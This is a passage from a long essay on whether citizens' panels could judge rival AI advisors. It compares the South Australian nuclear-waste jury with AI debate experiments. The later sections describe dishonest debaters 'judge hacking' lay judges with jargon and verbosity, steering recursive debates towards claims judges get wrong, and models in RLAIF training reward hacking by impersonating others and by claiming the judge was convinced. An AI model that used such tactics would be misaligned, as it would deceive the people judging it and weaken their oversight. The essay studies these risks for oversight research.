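DemocracyCo also arranged a session for the whole jury at which Mike Young, who had chaired the commission's committee on economic modelling, spoke before Denniss. According to Manning, Young had 12 minutes and no right of reply, while the opposing economists had more than 100 minutes over the day. That comparison probably overstates the imbalance, because the economics panel held three sessions for different groups of jurors. If Manning added them together, no single juror heard the critics for that long. The jury had also heard from Weatherill and the royal commissioner, Kevin Scarce, on its first day.

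The witnesses on the safety of transporting and storing waste leaned the other way. Ian Hore-Lacy, an analyst at the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, sat on that panel. He reports in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that all eight speakers were positive and that they addressed between 200 and 220 jurors. Jurors chose which three of the five panels to attend, so even people on the same jury heard different evidence, and someone could have attended the economics panel and missed the safety panel, or the reverse.

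#### The verdict and the complaints

On 6 November, about two thirds of the jury voted against taking the waste under any circumstances. SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'* puts the figure at 70%. The remaining third supported pursuing the plan under conditions. In its report, the majority cited consent, economics, trust and safety as its reasons. It named the four critical witnesses in the paragraph on economics. It also noted that some jurors were less concerned about safety. One would expect this pattern if the witnesses had influenced the jury subject by subject, but jurors might equally have chosen critical economists because they already doubted the economics.

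Nigel McBride, who headed the business group Business SA, called the report rushed and said people without technical training could not have reached an informed decision in the time. Caroline Moran, a juror and clinical researcher, partly agreed. She told the news agency AAP that many jurors had not read the royal commission's report thoroughly, but thought the jury had succeeded as a test of the community's gut feeling. Craig Wilkins of the Conservation Council, which opposed the plan, said the government had taken a method meant for fewer than 50 people and used it with a group seven times larger, without enough time or money.

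Carson accepts much of this. The organisers made serious timing errors on the last two days, and meeting on both days of each weekend left jurors too little time to read and reflect. The government allowed six months for a consultation that ideally needed two years. newDemocracy did not have the final say over the process, because there were too many layers of responsibility. In the later stages, some jurors wore red dots on their name tags to signify a no vote. newDemocracy received about 30 comments from jurors who found the group intimidating.

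Carson also defends parts of the work. On the fourth day, jurors talked in groups of seven, moved to new tables to share what they had learned, and then wrote the main arguments on single pages, which produced a good draft. She thinks the final report contained insights that neither the royal commission nor a parliamentary inquiry had produced. As an organiser she has some reason to think well of the report, but she also describes failures that she had reason to hide.

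Premier Weatherill at first called the verdict one input among many. According to an article on linksunten, an activist website, the opposition leader declared the plan dead the following week, and Weatherill said the same in 2017.

### Whether the jury judged the economics or the government

Blandy praised the jurors for seeing that the promised riches rested on flimsy evidence. He was a witness for the winning side, so his praise is not independent, but some of the evidence supports him. Johnson told the jury that the business case left out the cost of accidents, and agreed that the proposal needed a lot more work. The jurors had good reason to believe these statements because Johnson had more reason than any other witness to deny them. Anyone could also understand that a price is uncertain when there are no customers. The jurors could therefore conclude that nobody should rely on the financial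 model yet, even if they couldn't follow it.

Manning replies that the critics' own assumptions were untested and that economics professors had reviewed the commission's model. He adds that none of the four specialised in the economics of nuclear fuel. The project never went ahead, so nobody will find out what foreign customers would have paid.

Doubt about the forecast does not explain the strength of the verdict, however. If the business case was merely unproven, a jury that cared only about money might have recommended more research. Suppose further studies cost A$100 million, and that the state would earn A$100 billion if they confirmed the forecast and nothing if they did not. The studies would be worth their cost if the chance of confirmation exceeded

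100 million / 100 billion = 1 in 1,000.

Even a very sceptical juror could put the chance higher than that. But the calculation assumes that the studies would give a reliable answer and that the state would stop if the answer was no, and a distrustful juror would reject those assumptions. The jury's majority said in its report that continued investigation was part of the government's political agenda, and that the terms of the royal commission had steered the public towards a yes.

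This distrust began before the jury met. One member of the public, quoted in InDaily's *Nuclear jury about the big picture, not manufacturing consent* (2016), accused the government of manipulating a small group to get the answer it wanted. Carson thinks the government's publicity made such suspicions plausible. newDemocracy had advised officials to ask open questions and avoid promoting an outcome, but much of the material the officials distributed was one-sided. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided.

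Many jurors also had objections that no forecast could have resolved. According to the report, Aboriginal consent was essential and absent, and many members thought they had no right to make an irreversible decision for future generations. A juror could hold these views about values and political authority while accepting all of the commission's figures. Most likely, the jury identified real weaknesses in the business case but would have rejected the plan even if the case had been stronger. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of how well the jurors could judge economists.

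Recruitment may also have affected the jury's result. In a poll of 4,016 people that Hore-Lacy cites, 42.2% supported further investigation and 36.8% opposed it. A minority of the jury argued that opponents were more likely to volunteer because the invitation had announced the question. Carson disagrees, and estimates that about 5% of jurors arrived with strongly held views, much as in the general population. The poll respondents and the jurors answered different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. A confidential survey of the jurors before they heard any witness would have shown how far they changed their minds.

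### Evidence that a list was fair

Complaints from both sides don't show that a witness list was balanced. In South Australia, McBride thought anti-nuclear views were over-represented, while some jurors saw a bias towards the industry, and either could have been right. Equal numbers of witnesses are also weak evidence of balance. They can create false balance on a disputed fact if nearly all specialists agree. On a question of values, the panel should hear from the people who would bear the consequences, however few they are. Manning says the jury heard only one Aboriginal viewpoint on the waste plan, although Aboriginal South Australians disagreed about it. The organisers could have corrected that without changing the balance between supporters and opponents.

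Better records would be an inexpensive start. Organisers could publish everyone they considered, who refused and why, who objected to whom, and how many minutes each position received on each subject. In Scotland, this would have shown readers that the jurors heard seven of the 25 people approached. Before anyone votes, organisers should also publish the rule for adding witnesses. The rival camps could then say in advance whether they accept the list of subjects and approve of the person speaking for their side. A camp that had approved its witness would have weaker grounds for complaint if it lost.

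None of this shows whether a different witness list would have changed the result, which organisers can test only with more than one panel. Carson now thinks South Australia should have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, each with its own witnesses, before bringing them together. If each camp had named a dozen acceptable witnesses and the organisers had drawn lots to decide which of them each jury heard, similar votes across the seven juries would suggest that the choice of individuals mattered little. To test the balance between the camps, the organisers could give three juries one mix of witnesses and four juries another. Votes would vary even among juries with the same mix, because jurors differ and influence one another, so the organisers would need to check whether juries with different mixes disagreed more than that.

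If both camps left the same gap in their lists, as the experts in Copenhagen did on patents, even seven juries would all share it. Organisers could look for such gaps by giving the transcript to specialists who took no part in the hearing and asking them for the most important point that nobody made. The organisers could then put that point to the panel, with a reply from anyone who disputes it, and hold the vote again.

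## How well people judge debates between AI systems

Organisers of citizens' panels struggle to find two equally able witnesses, and they rarely know which one is right. Researchers who study AI debate can instead have one AI system argue both sides, show the same transcript to many people, and choose questions with known answers, so they can measure how often lay judges are right.

The main aim of debates between AI systems is to train the systems better. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the ratings become unreliable when people can't check the answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018 and supported the idea with an experiment in which debaters helped a limited judge to classify images.

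### What the judge can see

María Victoria Carro and colleagues review the later tests in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about a passage of text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, judges did better with debate when the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not see. A 2024 experiment with the same arrangement also found gains, and its non-expert human judges were up to 88% accurate.

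Most of this work compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. If people do no better with debate than with consultancy, adding an opponent has not helped them.

Some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. But two AI advisors may disagree about how to interpret reports that anyone can read, and the hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about such disagreements.

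### Ten unfamiliar topics

In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They gave the debaters no hidden text.

Participants first said which of two general statements about a topic they believed, for example about whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose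 again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

Of the 92 people who only read a debate and then answered again, 38 (41.3%) were right before reading it and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Of the 80 people in consultancy, who heard from a single advisor, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

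| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right at the end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51% | 49% | 38–60% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41% | 58% | 47–67% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 51% | 58% | 49–67% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52% | 62% | 54–70% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50% | 57% | 48–66% |
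| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43% | 63% | 51–73% |
| Debate, then a confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 46% | 65% | 54–75% |

The last column gives the range of true accuracy rates that fit each result reasonably well. Most of these ranges are calculated as if the answers were independent, so they are probably a little too narrow, especially for people who had talked to each other.

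### Better than before, but better than guessing?

Someone who tossed a coin between the two statements would be right 50% of the time. With 92 judges, the standard error of the result after debate is

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points,

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. It includes 50%. The rise from 41.3% was statistically significant, but this group alone doesn't show that people who read a debate do better than a coin.

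The pattern of changed answers suggests that the debates did not merely unsettle people and leave them guessing. The researchers had made the false statements plausible, and people with wrong general beliefs began with only 20% of answers right, so guessing alone would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. But guessing should have led people to switch at about the same rate whether they began with the right or the wrong answer. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one (11%).

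A better estimate includes everyone who had read a debate on the question they were answering, and uses their answers from before they talked to other judges. Adding the two discussion groups brings the total to 324 people. Their accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (interval about 53% to 64%). So these debates seem to have improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, not sixteen, and left people modestly better than chance.

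The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. The final accuracies differed by 9 points, but the interval runs from about –6 to 24. The consultancy group also had more people whose general beliefs were right (48) than wrong (32), while the debate group was almost evenly split.

Debate did not remove the effect of people's prior beliefs either. After debate, people with accurate general beliefs chose the true statement 70% of the time, compared with 44% for people with inaccurate ones. The second group had improved the most but still scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

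### Judges with firm beliefs about Covid-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people have strong feelings about, Covid-19. The claims included whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it.

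Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy in the debate sessions was already well above 50% at the start, and the gain was about seven points. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would.

Judges' accuracy under consultancy depended heavily on whether the consultant was right, which the average doesn't show. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the true answer, but in only 37% when it argued for the false one. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept that answer only about half of the time. Consultants were more persuasive when they were right, correcting about three quarters of judges' wrong answers. Even so, an official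 who relies on one fluent AI advisor risks adopting its mistakes.

Much of debate's advantage came from stopping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They finished 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved somewhat under both procedures, so the difference for them was under five points and could easily be due to chance.

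The sceptics' improvement is encouraging for panels on divisive subjects, where motivated reasoning is the obvious worry. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers selected 68 people from a pool of 650, and these judges could decide each claim without giving up their wider views on the pandemic.

### Votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues got their best human results from votes among people who never met. After people had judged the debates individually, the researchers grouped those who had read the same debate in different parts of the study into threes. In a simple majority vote, 45 of the 72 groups were right.

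In the weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence. If two judges chose one statement with confidence 40 and 45, and the third chose the other with confidence 90, the third judge would win by 90 to 85. Weighted voting produced 47 correct verdicts, or 65.3%, which is the highest figure in the human experiments but only two more correct verdicts than the simple vote.

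Voting itself probably helped about as much as expected. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 63% of the time by Condorcet's formula, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved.

The group's membership mattered much more than the voting rule. With weighted votes, groups in which most members had the right general belief chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 44% for groups in which most had the wrong one. There were 36 groups of each kind, so the overall accuracy was 65%. A panel that resembled a mostly misinformed public would contain more people with the wrong belief, and its votes would be less accurate than that.

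In the discussion experiment, people read a debate, gave their answers and then joined a chat room with one to three others. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Of the 127 people, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 were right after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a separate experiment, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI judges that took opposite sides. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance.

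In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, by contrast, a minute of conversation improved people's estimates. Those participants could each contribute something, such as a rough idea of the height of a building they had visited. Carro's participants had little to tell each other, because they had all read the same short transcript on a subject that few of them knew. Members of a citizens' panel fall somewhere between these two groups, since they hear the same witnesses but bring different experience.

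### Panels of AI judges

Developers would also like AI systems to judge debates, because human judges are slow and expensive. Most of the larger models that Carro and colleagues tested already knew most of the answers before the debate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to adopt a right or wrong general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% but did not improve that of Claude Sonnet 4.

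The researchers also built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and made them agree on a verdict. The panels' majorities were right in 189 of 386 cases before discussion, and the agreed verdicts were right in 170. When agreement was compulsory, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of judges in the majority. When it was optional, 25% of minority judges and 8% of majority judges changed theirs.

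Forcing panels to agree may do less harm than these verdicts suggest. The researchers counted the roughly 16 panels that failed to agree as wrong. If most of those panels began with a correct majority, deadlock would explain much of the net loss of 19 correct verdicts. An organiser could avoid that part of the loss by letting deadlocked panels report a split vote.

Discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels, which combined models from different companies and gave each a different demographic character. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, but fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven identical models. In the identical panels, minority judges with the right general belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, and those with the wrong belief adopted one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved more judges towards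 the correct answer.

The mixed panels' gain does not establish that variety improves a panel's judgment. These panels varied both the models and the characters, so it is unclear which helped. They also began with more correct answers, and the planted false beliefs were weaker in some of their members. Part of the gain may have come from models reverting to information from their training, whereas human novices have no such prior knowledge to fall back on.

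Adding judges did not help much either. Moving from three to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any procedure. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain this kind of result. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's combined error is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Averaging the judgments of three judges cuts the variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In one study, small AI models checked whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Discussion among models never beat the strongest participant working alone.

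### When an AI critic helps an AI judge

Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest a reason why debate helps some judges and not others. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was correct. No system was assigned an answer to defend, so the consultancy condition was fairer than one that forces a consultant to argue for a false answer.

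Adding a critic improved the judge's performance in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once the critic had spoken. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

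Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. But the result fits what happened in Copenhagen in 2003, when the most damaging challenges to the economists came from other experts. It also suggests that asking a judge to verify particular claims may help more than prolonging the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further by replacing the contest with a joint effort to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Mazur reached a similar view of the science court after watching human scientists compare their claims.

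### Rhetoric in detective cases

If judges respond to how an argument sounds, a debater can win without being right. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested for it with 369 people and four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants saw the debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

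The researchers rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques and left the other side's unchanged. They applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others.

| Technique | What the debater did | Estimated shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a point from its opening as the standard for everything else | 9.2 points | –2.4 to 20.4 |
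| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | –3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 points | –3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a further reason and supporting facts | 11.1 points | –0.8 to 22.3 |

Together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The verbosity result is also ambiguous, because judges persuaded by an additional relevant reason may be responding to evidence rather than length.

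The average also conceals an odd pattern. When neither side used a technique, 71% of participants chose the side that spoke first. When the first side used one, 67% chose it, and when the second side did, 50% chose the first. The researchers' figure is half the gap between the last two numbers:

(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6.

Compared with the unmanipulated debates, the techniques helped the second speaker a good deal but did not help the first. Only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so the true baseline could be well below 71%, and the techniques could have helped the two speakers more evenly.

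The researchers also tested each manipulated version on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none moved the other way, and rewrote the rest until they met this test. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. The screening doesn't make the danger unrealistic, though, because training an AI system to win debates would also select for persuasive effect, and much more thoroughly.

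A small shift matters more when many people vote. Suppose a debate would otherwise split judges evenly, but rhetoric gives each judge a 58.6% chance of choosing the manipulated side. A majority of 101 independent judges would then choose that side about 96% of the time.

Few participants recognised the manipulation. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, but so did 49% in the debates without manipulation. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side less often than other participants, 48% against 63%. However, the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Familiarity with the technique or with debating gave no clear protection.

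In manipulated debates, more confident people were somewhat more likely to choose the manipulated side, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, judgements with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence might therefore improve verdicts when debaters are honest but worsen them when debaters are manipulative.

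Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally mean that the stories in which it spoke first were easier. Showing each story in reverse order to half of the participants would distinguish between these explanations.

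In the debates without manipulation, participants identified the culprit only 51% of the time. The researchers had made the cases difficult by picking the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often thought guilty. Nobody gave a verdict before reading the debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped. But lay judges can evidently do no better than chance after reading arguments from two opposed advocates who work from the same facts.

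### What a policy dispute adds

Each question in these experiments had one right answer and one wrong answer, so a judge could do well by noticing which case was weaker. In a real dispute, two AI advisors on a pesticide could both be wrong, or each could be right about something different. The stronger case may also omit something important, as the experts' answer about patents did in Copenhagen. Two copies of one model are especially likely to omit the same thing.

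The false side also had an unusual handicap in Carro and colleagues' debates, because its arguments had to stay consistent with a false general belief. A debater on American aviation policy, for example, had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed, while its opponent could mention Concorde. A misleading policy advisor would choose a claim that was easier to defend. Claude Opus 4.5 was also instructed to argue a side rather than trained to win, and newer models may argue more persuasively.

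The answer key was open to some doubt. The researchers wrote the statements from specialist sources but had no domain experts check them. For example, they counted as right the general belief that 3D printing had made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Policy disputes often depend on definitions like this.

Almost none of the debate questions ask judges to assess a forecast. One question asked for the consultancy firm McKinsey's estimate of the number of quantum computers in 2030, so a judge could answer correctly even if the estimate was wrong. But advice on a motorway or a pension plan depends on whether the forecasts themselves are accurate.

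Questions about values are harder still to include, because researchers can't score the answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by Carro and colleagues, AI systems debated subjective questions before an AI judge. The design let the researchers measure which side persuaded the judge, but not accuracy. Researchers would face the same problem with a panel that chose between two AI advisors on abortion.

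Most participants also spent only minutes on a short transcript. A citizens' panel holds longer hearings and has time to have a specialist check an advisor's sources. The experiments did not test whether these conditions would raise lay judges' accuracy from 59% to a level at which a minister could rely on their verdict about a disputed fact.

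## Whether citizens' panels could judge rival AI advisors

None of the experiments or assemblies described so far had a citizens' panel spend several days questioning two AI advisors. Some parts of a panel's job would be easier with AI advisors than with human witnesses, and others would be harder.

### What AI advisors could add to a hearing

In Cheonan, about 50 groups of citizens competed for a few timed exchanges with the two camps. An AI advisor could have answered every group at once, and each member separately, for very little money. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how governments consult citizens about AI, suggests that free chatbots could also help participants with technical language.

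Organisers could also repeat a hearing with the same AI advisors. The Scottish researchers couldn't get the same five witnesses to attend in three towns, but two AI advisors could appear before a dozen panels on one day.

Panels could also return to an earlier point in an argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language, and they proposed cross-examining saved copies of the debater. Suppose an advisor calls a road scheme "safe" and, when its opponent cites three injuries, replies that it only meant there were no deaths. The judge can ask a copy saved before the opponent spoke what "safe" meant, and its answer can't be tailored to the objection. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that experiments with human debaters cannot fully reproduce this kind of cross-examination.

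Developers can also require an advisor to give evidence for every factual claim. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters that supply links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Somebody still has to read a linked paper to check that it supports the claim. Human witnesses could send their sources in advance, but none of the seven in Scotland even sent their slides when the organisers asked for them.

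An official working alone with the advisors would get all of these benefits. The reason to prefer a panel is that an official has one set of blind spots, and an advisor that talks to the same official every day has many chances to find them. Twenty-four people chosen by lottery are likely to have more varied blind spots, and they serve for only one case, which gives an advisor less time to find them.

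Panels are slow, however. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion, while a ministry might ask an AI advisor dozens of questions in a morning. Most of those questions would not justify a panel, especially if a single advisor is usually right. Rahman and colleagues let a single advisor choose its side on claims about climate change, and it chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Debate still had an advantage, but it was only 3.8 percentage points, compared with 10 on Covid-19. Panels make more sense for a few large decisions on which advisors disagree.

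### What a panel can find out about an AI advisor

Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts all have some equivalent for AI advisors, but most of them tell a panel less.

| Evidence | Human expert | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Jurors often can't judge them | The same, and the advisor never runs out of replies |
| Interests | Employer, funding and career | Those of its developer and of whoever wrote its instructions |
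| Track record | Rarely available | Testers can ask thousands of questions, but an update may make the results obsolete |
| Agreement from others | Weak evidence if the experts share data | Weak evidence if developers used similar training data |
| Appraisals by others | Degrees, publications and reputation | Test scores, often for a different kind of task |

Jurors might fall back on an advisor's tone and apparent confidence. These are unreliable guides even with human witnesses, and developers can give a system any manner they like. UK AISI lists it as an open question whether AI systems have any trustworthy signals of this kind, perhaps in a model's internal workings, where researchers could look for them.

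Jurors can investigate an AI advisor's interests more easily if the organisers publish its instructions. An AI system has no career to protect, but a trade association could instruct it to play down a particular risk, and jurors would have no way of knowing without seeing those instructions.

A different problem is that two advisors trained on similar data may make the same mistake. People discussing the LessWrong forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that an AI critic might miss the same errors as a judge from the same family of models. Advisors from different companies may share fewer errors, but they have probably learned from many of the same documents.

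If officials convene a panel only when two advisors disagree, the panel can't correct errors that both advisors make. Suppose each advisor is wrong on 10% of questions, and half of those errors are shared. The advisors then agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time. Even a panel that settled every disagreement correctly would only reduce the officials' error rate from 10% to 5%. Officials could catch some of the remaining errors by sending panels a random sample of questions on which the advisors agree, with a human expert to argue against the shared answer.

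### Reliability tests in place of reputation

Testers can learn more about an AI advisor's past accuracy than a court usually learns about a witness's. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and allows models to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that tests without such a penalty encourage models to guess.

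The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

If a model can't answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 60%, it gives 24 wrong answers and declines the other 16.

The table compares this model with two others that have lower rates. All three are imaginary.

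| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 71% |
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 97% |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 94 | 83% |

As the last row shows, a system can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so jurors would also need to know how many it answered correctly. On one version of the firm's results page, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The next lowest was 12%, and the highest was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

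A panel should not rely on developers' own figures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the first archived copies of OpenAI's launch page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra. By 5:20 that afternoon, the page listed 2%, and the figure for the previous model had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes made the numbers reflect its best estimate of performance, which may be true, but jurors could not have checked that claim.

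Reliability tests could therefore do part of what reputation does for human experts, provided that an independent tester examines the exact version the panel will use, at the same settings and on questions from the relevant field. But AA-Omniscience measures recall of established facts, and a model that can recall the dose limits in every country may still be poor at judging whether a new study justifies changing them.

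### How AI advisors persuade people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They used 19 AI models to try to change people's opinions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They then compared people's opinions with those of a control group.

The researchers tested whether AI models are more persuasive when they tailor their arguments to each listener. They gave some models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics as well. Personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to the average change of opinion, and no method added more than one point. Tailoring is therefore a smaller worry than many people assume, although an advisor that spent five weekends with the same jurors would learn far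 more about them than these models did.

The researchers found that models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Jurors who try to follow the evidence could be especially vulnerable to such an advisor, because it seems to give them the evidence they want.

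Special training also made a small, freely available model more persuasive. The researchers built a second model that predicted which of several replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the small model's replies. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model's. A campaign group could probably afford to do the same.

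Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so jurors who chat privately with an advisor may be easier to sway than jurors who read its answers. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a false claim from an assembly's first weekend could still influence its vote.

The experiments measured opinions, not whether people chose the right side of a factual dispute. Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, and an opponent might reduce the effect considerably. But jurors would need help to check so many claims. If two advisors each made 25 claims to each of 24 jurors, specialists would have 1,200 claims to check, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each.

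### Judge hacking and the case for juries

An advisor need not deceive people about everything. In a recursive debate, two AI systems keep dividing their disagreement into smaller claims until they reach one that a human can judge. This lets the human settle a dispute without following all of it, but a dishonest debater can influence which claim the human sees. Suppose people judge 99% of such claims correctly and are reliably wrong about the rest. If the debater can steer towards any of 200 claims, the chance that people are wrong about at least one of them is

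1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, identifies this kind of systematic error as a weak point of debate. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

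A jury can be harder to fool than a single official. Suppose a rhetorical trick works on 30% of people, independently of one another. It has a 30% chance of working on an official, but only about a 1% chance of winning over a majority of 24 jurors, which takes at least 13. If the trick works on 70% of people, however, it has a 70% chance of working on the official and about a 97% chance of winning over a majority of the jury, so the official is the safer judge. Voudouris and colleagues likewise predict that when jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error and adding jurors doesn't help.

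Jurors chosen by lottery vary in age, class and region, but they may still share the biases an advisor would exploit, because people of every age and class may be impressed by jargon.

Voudouris and colleagues also ask how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether AI systems should sit alongside people. Carro and colleagues' experiments provide some first evidence on all four questions. On mixed juries, Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. In their own experiment, though, discussion with AI judges helped people little. The researchers also assigned the statements that debaters had to defend. The results therefore show how judges do on average, but not how they would do against an advisor free to look for the claim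 most likely to fool them, a case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial.

AI systems can learn to exploit a judge without being told to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and let an AI judge decide the rewards; no people served as judges. A model trained without an opponent learned to win rewards without solving the problems, using tactics such as impersonation and writing that the judge was convinced. Adding an opponent reduced this. When the researchers weakened the judge, an extra rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

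If an advisor found a weakness common to all the jurors, the vote might look unusually convincing. *When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper, analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. The rule makes sense if someone may have compromised the whole court. For example, suppose 24 jurors would normally each have a 70% chance, independently, of choosing the correct side of a difficult dispute. They would all choose it only about once in 5,000 hearings. If an advisor fools all of them in 1% of hearings, a unanimous vote is much more likely to result from manipulation than from agreement on the truth. Jurors would be expected to agree on an easy question, so organisers should investigate a unanimous verdict only when they had good reason to expect disagreement.

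### AI in assemblies so far

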